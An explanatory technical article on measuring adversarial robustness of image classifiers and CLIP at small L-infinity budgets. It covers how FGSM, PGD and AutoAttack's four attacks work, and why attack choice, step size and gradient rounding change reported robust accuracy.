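# AutoAttack at small perturbation budgets: why robust accuracy depends on the attacks used and on the training budget

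## What does robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 measure?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier labels correctly however an adversary alters them, as long as no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation budget ε. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the classifier and counting the images on which every attack fails. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has since become the usual minimum test.

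A budget of 2/255 is small. Digital images normally store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attacks work with these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255, and a budget of 2/255 (about 0.0078) lets the adversary move every value up or down by up to two steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier should not change its output over differences smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. Ordinary classifiers are nonetheless sensitive to changes of about this size. The paper reports changing the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest bit of the encoding.

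### The worst case inside a box

For an image x, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It keeps their order, so it never changes the prediction.

The adversary can choose any image in the L∞ ball of radius ε around x. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single value, so the adversary can change all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by up to ε at once. This ball is shaped like a box, trimmed slightly because no value may fall below 0 or rise above 1. An adversarial example is an image in the box that the classifier mislabels, although it labels x correctly.

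A test image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels every point in its box correctly. The box includes the unperturbed image x, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. It also cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one.

Checking every image within the budget is infeasible. Even if the adversary could change values only in whole 8-bit steps, a budget of 2/255 would allow five settings for most values, and a 32-by-32 colour image would have up to 5³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

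An attack replaces the check with a search for an adversarial example. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on that image. If it finds nothing, the box may hold no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the classifier stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below certified accuracy.

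### A linear classifier, worked through

An adversary can find the worst perturbation without a search if the margin, the logit of the correct class minus that of the runner-up, is a linear function of the pixel values. Suppose this function has weights w and equals m at the image x. A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. The adversary can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε, and lowers the margin most by choosing −ε where the weight is positive and +ε where it is negative. Each value then lowers the margin by ε·|wᵢ|, for a total of ε·g, where g is the sum of the absolute weights, their L1 norm. The label can flip only when ε·g reaches m.

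If m = 0.05 and g = 5, the worst perturbation at a budget of 2/255 lowers the margin by 0.039, to 0.011, and the image is safe. At 4/255 it lowers the margin by 0.078 and the label flips, unless so many pixel values are already at 0 or 1 that the box is much smaller than usual. The threshold is ε = m/g = 0.01, or 2.55/255. Because the same classifier can be robust on an image at one budget and not at another, a robust accuracy has no meaning without its ε.

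A g of 5 spread over 3,072 values gives an average weight of 0.0016, so no single pixel matters much. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial vulnerability by the way these small effects add up. The L∞ budget stays the same as images get larger, but an adversary can combine more small effects that push the margin in the same direction. Random noise pushes it in both directions, so most of the effects cancel. If the weights in the example are all equal in size and each value moves by 4/255 in a random direction, the margin typically shifts by about 0.0014, against 0.078 in the worst case. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by noise and still fail against an adversary with the same budget. Training on noise does not help much either. In one control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial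 images.

With more than two classes, the adversary can choose which class to target, and the runner-up is not always the easiest. Suppose a third class trails the correct one by 0.08, but the weights of its margin have an L1 norm of 12. That class overtakes the correct one at ε = 0.08/12 ≈ 0.0067, or 1.7/255, so the image is not robust at 2/255, even though it looked robust when only the runner-up was considered.

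### From one gradient step to many

In a deep network the margin is not linear, but close to x the gradient does the work of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear recipe to a loss L that is high when the classifier is wrong:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. For logistic regression, which is linear, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. On one such model, which separates handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a far larger budget than any used for photographs.

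A deep network bends inside the box. The gradient at x may point the wrong way once the image has moved, and one long step can end far from the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

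xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest permitted one. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.) In an L∞ box the projection is only clipping: first to the range from x − ε to x + ε, then to the range from 0 to 1.

Whoever runs PGD chooses the step size α, the number of steps and the starting point. Ten steps of 0.1/255 from x can cover only half of a 2/255 budget, while very long steps move the image from one face of the box to the opposite one. The search can start at x or at a random point in the box. *ATAC*, a 2025 paper on defending image classifiers, describes the common random start, which shifts each value by a random amount between −ε and ε. Random starts allow several attempts on the same image, and the attack succeeds if any attempt does.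 On the MNIST digits, at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 93.2% with 40 steps from one start and 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how much the upper bound for a single model can change with the attack. The network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. These 2017 figures show only that the network's robust accuracy at that budget was at most 45.8%.

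All three are white-box attacks, meaning they use the model's weights and hence its gradients. A black-box attack either uses only the model's outputs or, in a transfer attack, creates images on a substitute model and applies them to the target. The same CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 64.2% on seven-step PGD images made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, on images made on a copy without robust training. Robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists, not on how much an attacker knows, so Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model completely. Black-box attacks are still useful in testing because they can succeed where a model's gradients are misleading, and AutoAttack includes one.

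### Training on the worst case

PGD is also half of the main defense. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the box of L(θ, x′, y) ]

In practice, the inner maximization is a short run of PGD against the current weights, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images PGD returns. The training budget is the ε that bounds the inner maximization, and it can differ from the evaluation budget, which is the ε allowed for attacks at test time.

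A network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and cut the error rate on FGSM images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images alone had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD, a failure that a test with FGSM would not have revealed.

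### CLIP as a classifier

Much of the recent work at 2/255 concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images without a fixed list of classes. Its image encoder and text encoder map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP is trained on large batches of images with their captions. Training adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs get a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and all other pairings in the batch get a low one.

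The result works as a "zero-shot" classifier, meaning it was not trained on the dataset it classifies. The user writes a description for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description lies closest to the image. For an attack, the text vectors are constants, the cosine similarities are the logits, and an adversarial example is an image in the box that lies closer to a wrong description than to the right one (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*). FGSM and PGD apply without change. CLIP also divides the similarities by a temperature, typically 0.01, before the softmax. In the linear example, this multiplies both m and g by 100, so the true robust accuracy doesn't change.

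Without a defense, robust accuracy at 2/255 is close to zero. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, tested a CLIP model on 16 datasets in October 2026. Its average accuracy was 65.60% on clean images and 0.35% at 2/255, under two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with 20 steps each. The 0.35% is an upper bound, but stronger attacks could lower it only slightly.

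The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses class labels, with the cross-entropy over ImageNet's class descriptions as the loss in the min-max problem above. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to keep the vector of a perturbed image near the original CLIP's vector for the clean image. In tests by Cui and colleagues, with training and evaluation budgets of 2/255, TeCoA reached 26.33% robust accuracy and FARE 29.34%, while clean accuracy fell to 49.20% and 57.09%, respectively. These robust accuracies are also upper bounds, and here a stronger attack could still lower them.

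### Which budgets are customary

Croce and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used thresholds from earlier work and required that no permitted change alter the true label. A budget of ε = 0.5 or more violates that condition, because the adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey a single label, so it fails on every image of every other class. Even so, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 in 2015. Mądry and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to an evaluation that used only FGSM.

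A perturbation within a small budget certainly doesn't change an image's correct label, but the test covers few of the ways an image can change. Most rotations and colour shifts fall outside an L∞ box of any commonly used size, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

Budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 are common in two lines of work. One is certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares methods at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on two reduced versions of ImageNet. It omits 8/255 because a different family of methods performs best at that budget.

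The convention is less settled in work on CLIP and the vision-language models built on it. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA trained only at 1/255, with two PGD steps. Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 4/255, which they call standard for ImageNet, and also at 2/255, to keep more of CLIP's clean accuracy. Later papers use one or more of these budgets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) has a light setting at 1/255 and a stronger one at 2/255, while *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains at 1/255 and evaluates at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Cui and colleagues use 2/255 by default for CLIP. They also use it to evaluate LLaVA, a model that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures.

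## What does AutoAttack run, and how does it combine the results?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier in a fixed order and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance because badly tuned attacks had made weak defenses look robust. The user supplies only the model, the labelled images and the perturbation budget ε.

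### APGD: PGD with an automatic step size

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. With most step sizes, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps may be no stronger than a much shorter one. Auto-PGD (APGD) instead adjusts its step size based on the number of iterations available. It starts with long steps to explore the whole box and shortens them when progress slows.

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₜ to an intermediate point uₜ₊₁. APGD then goes three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of its previous move:

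xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The second term is momentum, which keeps part of the earlier direction. This matters most at the start, when the steps are long. The first step size is 2ε, which at a budget of 2/255 is 4/255, the full width of the box. The PGD step therefore moves every pixel value to one face or the other, wherever it started.

Suppose a pixel value starts 0.5/255 above its original value and the gradient first points up. The first iteration has no earlier move to use, so it is a plain PGD step and takes the value to the upper face of the box, at +2/255. If the gradient then points down, plain PGD with the same step size would move the value down by 4/255, to −2/255. APGD moves it down by three quarters of that distance, 3/255, and up by a quarter of the previous move, 0.375/255, so it ends at −0.625/255, inside the box.

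APGD reviews the step size at a few checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%. With the 100 iterations that AutoAttack uses, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
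- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search that keeps overshooting. The second detects one that cycles, where the loss rises on most steps but then drops back and never exceeds its earlier maximum. The table shows the schedule at ε = 2/255, and its last column gives the step size after each checkpoint if the run halves it every time.

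| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises in the loss needed to pass the first condition | Step size after halving every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 2/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 1/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 0.5/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 0.25/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.125/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.063/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.031/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.016/255 |

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it should continue from the best point found rather than the most recent one.

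The checkpoint schedule scales with the number of iterations. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached higher values in the end, because they spent longer exploring. In the 20-step runs that Cui and colleagues used on CLIP, the formula puts the first checkpoint at iteration 5 and all eight within the 20 steps, so the search is compressed and differs from the first 20 steps of a 100-step run.

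AutoAttack starts each APGD run at a random point in the box. The phrase "no restarts" in descriptions of the suite means there is only one such run. The code records any misclassified image the run passes through, so a later step cannot undo a success.

### The loss that APGD maximizes

APGD works with any loss, and AutoAttack runs it with two. One is cross-entropy. For logits z₁, …, z_K and correct class y it is

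CE = −z_y + log( e^z₁ + … + e^z_K )

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class y has weight −(1 − p_y) and every other class i has weight pᵢ, where p_y and pᵢ are softmax probabilities. If p_y is close to 1, all these weights are close to zero, and rounding can turn them into exact zeros. The sign of the gradient then gives the attack no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

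A defense can cause this without becoming any more robust, because multiplying all logits by a large number pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein therefore wanted a loss that, like the prediction itself, doesn't change when the logits are shifted or rescaled. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. The numerator is the margin from the linear example. Adding a constant to all logits cancels in both differences, and multiplying them by a positive constant cancels in the ratio. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when the label flips.

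Suppose the logits are 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.33 and the DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss at −0.25 but reduces the cross-entropy to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

The denominator also steers the attack toward points where one particular label is about to overtake the correct one, because the loss rises as the runner-up's logit approaches the correct class's logit and moves further above the third-highest.

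The standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The new denominator is necessary because the old one can cancel the numerator. If the target is the class in third place, the old formula gives −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is −1 for any image, so the attack has no gradient to follow. With the average of the third and fourth logits, the same target in the example gives −4/4.5 = −0.89, which changes with the image.

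### Why nine target classes?

In the three-class linear example, a perturbation within the 2/255 budget could raise only the third class's score above the correct class's. An attack on that image therefore fails if it targets only the runner-up, but succeeds if it goes on to target the third class.

AutoAttack ranks the wrong classes by their logits on the clean image and targets the top nine one at a time, with 100 iterations for each. It runs them separately because different classes may require the pixels to move in different directions, and a gradient step can follow only one. Once a run succeeds, AutoAttack stops attacking that image.

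Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet, where a vulnerable class ranked lower is never targeted. The cross-entropy attack and Square Attack have no fixed target class, so they can still cause a misclassification into such a class.

The first release of AutoAttack used only untargeted attacks. In the README of *AutoAttack* (2020), the official code repository, Croce and Hein say they switched to targeted attacks in August 2020 for speed, accuracy and datasets with many classes. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, targeted APGD left fewer images correctly classified than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 cases. An "AutoAttack" figure from before August 2020 may therefore come from a different set of attacks.

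### FAB: the nearest point where the label changes

APGD searches for any adversarial example within the budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. AutoAttack compares the size of that perturbation with ε.

The method rests on the calculation from the linear example, where the label flips at a distance of m/g. In a deep network, the set of points at which class t draws level with the correct class y is a curved surface, the decision boundary. Near the current image FAB replaces it with a flat one. The estimated L∞ distance to that flat boundary is

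| z_y − z_t | / ‖ ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t ‖₁

which is the margin divided by the L1 norm of its gradient, or m/g again.

FAB then finds the nearest point on the flat boundary where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. This projection has an exact solution, which takes about as long to compute as sorting the pixel values. If the flat boundary doesn't cross the permitted range, FAB takes the corner of the range closest to the boundary.

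Repeating this step would soon reach the real boundary, but perhaps far from the original image, which is a weakness of the earlier attack DeepFool. FAB therefore computes two projections, one from the current image and one from the original, and moves to a weighted average of them. Both projections lie on the flat boundary, so their average does too. The projection from the original gets more weight when the current image is far from the boundary, because the flat approximation is reliable only near the point where FAB computed it.

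The step deliberately goes slightly too far to make sure it crosses the boundary. When it does, FAB saves the adversarial example if it is the closest so far, then moves 10% of the way back toward the original image and starts again from there. After the last iteration, it evaluates the classifier three more times along the line between the closest example and the original image, looking for the point where the label changes.

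In the linear example with m = 0.05 and g = 5, the boundary lies 2.55/255 away. With an overshoot of 5%, the first step ends at 2.68/255, where the predicted label has changed. Moving 10% of the way back to the original image gives 2.41/255, where the classifier is right again. The final search along the line returns 2.55/255, which is exact because the classifier is linear. The image is therefore robust at a budget of 2/255 but not at 3/255. One run is enough to establish both results, whereas PGD would need a new run for each budget.

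FAB has no step size to tune, and Croce and Hein prove that its output stays the same when the logits are shifted or rescaled. It still relies on gradients, so it needs a classifier whose gradients are at least somewhat informative.

The original, untargeted version of FAB compares the distances to all wrong classes at every iteration and moves toward the nearest boundary. This requires the gradient of every logit, which means 1,000 gradients per iteration on ImageNet. The targeted version in AutoAttack considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, so it needs one gradient per iteration, that of the difference between their two logits. Running it on nine targets for 100 iterations each takes 900 gradients, fewer than one iteration of the untargeted version on ImageNet.

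### Square Attack: random patches

The fourth attack, introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses only the model's logits. It is a random search that proposes a change to the input, keeps it if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks, and otherwise discards it.

Square Attack searches efficiently because it only proposes changes that move pixel values by the full +ε or −ε, as successful L∞ perturbations usually do. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. Convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns.

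In every later iteration, the attack picks a square at a random position. For each colour channel, it adds either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square and clips the result back to the box. At ε = 2/255, a perturbation of −2/255 that receives +4/255 ends at +2/255, and one already at +2/255 stays there. This sets each channel of the square to a perturbation of +ε or −ε, so the attack uses the full budget at every step, except where a pixel value reaches 0 or 1 first.

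Square Attack changes square patches of the image because convolutional networks process images through small square filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that these networks react strongly to square patches in which all values of a channel change in the same direction.

In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. For a 32 by 32 pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and then 4. The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000, which would bring the side down to 2 pixels. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries without compressing the schedule, so it never reaches those last two sizes.

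One query is one evaluation of the classifier on one image. The attack stops at the first adversarial example it finds, so it uses all 5,000 queries only on images for which it finds none.

### How the four results become one

AutoAttack first sets aside the clean images that the classifier gets wrong. It then runs cross-entropy APGD, targeted APGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack in that order, giving each attack only the images on which all earlier ones failed. The robust accuracy is the number of images on which all four attacks failed, divided by the total number of test images, including those set aside at the start.

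This takes the worst case for each image, which can be much lower than the result of the best single attack. Consider ten invented images that a classifier labels correctly, and two attacks that each break four of them:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | – | – | 60% |
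| Attack B | – | – | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| A or B | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | 40% |

Each attack alone leaves 60% of the images correctly classified, but only images 7 to 10 survive both, so the upper bound on robust accuracy is 40%. If the two attacks broke the same four images, the bound would stay at 60%, and if they had no image in common, it would fall to 20%. Adding a second attack similar to the first therefore lowers the bound only a little, even if both are strong, which is the argument for combining attacks that work on different principles. On one CIFAR-10 model from 2019, for instance, the strongest single attack left 31.19% of the images correctly classified, and all four together left 29.35%.

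In the cascade, attack B would receive only images 5 to 10 and break two of them. The log would show 60% after A and 40% after B. These figures don't show how many of the ten images B could break on its own, because B would not be run on images 3 and 4. A separate command in the official code runs every attack on all the images so users can compare the attacks.

For a deterministic classifier, the order of the attacks affects the running time but, in principle, not the result, because an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Random starts can still change the outcome on a few images, and the code lets users fix the random seed.

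AutoAttack runs the faster attacks first. If the cross-entropy APGD breaks an image, testing that image takes about 100 forward passes through the network and 100 backward passes, which compute the gradients. An image that no attack breaks takes roughly 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes, and Square Attack alone accounts for 5,000 of the forward ones. A robust model therefore takes much longer to test than a weak one, mostly because of the images that no attack breaks. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, notes that their individual effects had received little detailed attention. The components it names are the sequence of attacks, the random starts and the averaging over random transformations.

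### The standard, plus and rand versions

The repository contains three ready-made versions, and Croce and Hein list their contents as follows.

| Version | Attacks |
|---|---|
| standard | APGD on cross-entropy (one run), targeted APGD on DLR (9 targets), targeted FAB (9 targets), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| plus | APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on DLR and FAB, all untargeted with 5 restarts; Square Attack (5,000 queries); targeted APGD on DLR (9 targets); targeted FAB (9 targets) |
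| rand | APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on DLR, both untargeted with one run and 20 gradients averaged at each step |

"AutoAttack" without further detail normally means the standard version. The plus version contains all of the standard attacks and adds more random starts and the untargeted forms, so it takes more compute. In the custom mode, the user picks the attacks and changes their settings. A result from this mode should be reported with the list of attacks, since it may come from a much smaller suite.

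The rand version is for classifiers with a random component, such as noise that the model adds to each image before classifying it. The same image produces a different gradient each time, and any one gradient may point in almost any direction. At every step, the rand version computes the gradient 20 times at the same point and follows the average, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). If the random errors are independent, averaging 20 gradients shrinks the typical error by a factor of about 4.5.

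The rand version omits Square Attack, which Croce and Hein used on some of the randomized defenses in their 2020 paper. They ran it for 1,000 iterations and accepted a patch only if it improved the loss on average over 20 evaluations. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the correct label. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), the rand version's two gradient attacks can be ineffective when a model masks its gradients, meaning that the gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist.

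The cascade causes a second problem with randomized models. After each attack, the code classifies the candidate image once and removes it from the queue if the label is wrong. Suppose the first attack finds an image that fools the classifier 30% of the time, and the second could find one that fools it 90% of the time. There is a 30% chance that the code counts the first image as a success and skips the second attack. The code then logs the attack as successful, but the classifier will label the stored image correctly in 70% of later trials.

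In their 2020 experiments, Croce and Hein avoided this by classifying the candidates five times and keeping, for each test image, the one that the model misclassified most often. The GitHub user LYMDLUT (2024) proposed adding such repeated evaluations to the official code, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added them in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the repository. The official repository received no changes between May 2024 and September 2025, so users who test a randomized model need to check which selection rule their copy applies.

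### The warnings in the code

AutoAttack takes a function that accepts images with values from 0 to 1 and returns logits. Any further normalization must happen inside this function. Otherwise ε applies to the normalized values, and 2/255 no longer means two steps of an 8-bit image. At the end of a run, the code prints the size of the largest perturbation, which should be at most 0.00784 for ε = 2/255.

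Since September 2021 the code has also looked for models that the standard version does not suit. Before the first attack, it examines one batch of images for four problems:

- The model gives different outputs for the same image. The code then recommends the rand version.
- The outputs look like probabilities and not logits. For a very confident model the probabilities are close to 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the DLR loss is then stuck near −1.
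- The model computes gradients or runs an optimization while it classifies, as defenses do that "clean" an image first. The four attacks may be insufficient against such a model.
- The dataset has too few classes. The DLR loss needs a third-highest logit and its targeted form a fourth, and nine targets require ten classes.

During the DLR attacks, the code looks for images on which the gradient is exactly zero, since a gradient attack cannot move from there. After Square Attack, which runs last, the code checks whether that attack noticeably lowered the robust accuracy. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, while the three earlier attacks use its weights, so it should rarely succeed where they failed. If the drop is noticeable, the gradients were probably misleading, and a longer run of Square Attack or an adaptive attack, one designed for this particular defense, might lower the figure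 further.

None of these checks stops the run or changes the result. The program prints its warning and then the robust accuracy in the usual format, but readers of the finished paper see only the accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes the warning about randomized models as easy to miss.

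## Why do two attacks give the same model different robust accuracies?

When two attacks give a model different robust accuracies at the same budget and on the same images, at least one of them has missed adversarial examples. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lower one is always the better estimate. The gap can be large. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published a year earlier, at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. APGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the four attacks of AutoAttack together reduced it to 40.22%.

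An attack can miss adversarial examples because its step size doesn't suit the model, its loss has no usable gradient, or the model masks its gradients. Two attacks with none of these problems can still give different robust accuracies, because they may find adversarial examples for different images.

### Step size and number of steps

PGD's result depends on its step size, and the best step size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with three step sizes, each with 100 iterations and five random starts. The table shows the robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, with APGD for comparison.

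| Model | Step 0.8/255 | Step 2/255 | Step 16/255 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2019 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |

With a step of 16/255, the full width of the box, the search jumps from corner to corner. Croce and Hein compare this to a random search with some guidance from the gradient. It works well on models whose gradients mislead attacks that take short steps, such as the model by Mustafa and colleagues. It is the worst of the three step sizes on the model by Chan and colleagues. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, which has held up well under stronger attacks, the step size changes robust accuracy by only 1.3 points.

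APGD sets the step size automatically, but it isn't always the strongest attack. On the model by Zhang and Wang, PGD with the longest step lowered robust accuracy by almost five points more than APGD did. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, APGD with the cross-entropy loss was stronger than the best of six PGD variants on 32.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best all-round PGD variant reduced the models' average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. With the DLR loss, they reduced it to 50.47% and 48.53%.

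Too few steps can also make a weak model look robust. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-examined a 2019 defense that combines several networks. Its developers had tested it with only ten PGD steps. On 100 images, the defense classified 48% correctly under the original attack and 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

Pintor and colleagues also found a programming error that makes two implementations of the same attack give different results. PGD can pass through an adversarial example and then move on to a point that the model classifies correctly. In 2022 the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search, so an evaluation with that code counts an image as robust if the model classifies that point correctly, even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

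### A cross-entropy gradient that rounds to zero

The cross-entropy loss caused the 79.67% in the opening example. Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits 120, 0 and −10, and the first class is correct. The softmax probabilities of the other two classes are about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ and 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use for such tests, cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both probabilities round to 0 and the correct class's probability becomes exactly 1. All the weights in the cross-entropy gradient are then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

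Dividing all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it restores the gradient:

| | Logits 120, 0, −10 | Logits 1.2, 0, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in single precision | 1, 0, 0 | 0.635, 0.191, 0.173 |
| Weights in the cross-entropy gradient | 0, 0, 0 | −0.365, 0.191, 0.173 |
| DLR loss | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so neither its value, −120/130, nor its gradient changes.

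Rounding distorts the gradient well before the gradient disappears. Once the correct class's logit leads by more than about 17, its probability rounds to 1 and its weight in the gradient rounds to zero, while the runner-up still has a tiny positive weight. The attack then optimizes for raising the runner-up's logit but not for lowering the correct one. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes a full step in this distorted direction.

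Croce and Hein confirmed the cause on the model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD barely lowered the model's accuracy. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, about three points above AutoAttack's result, rather than relying on the misleading figure from the original logits.

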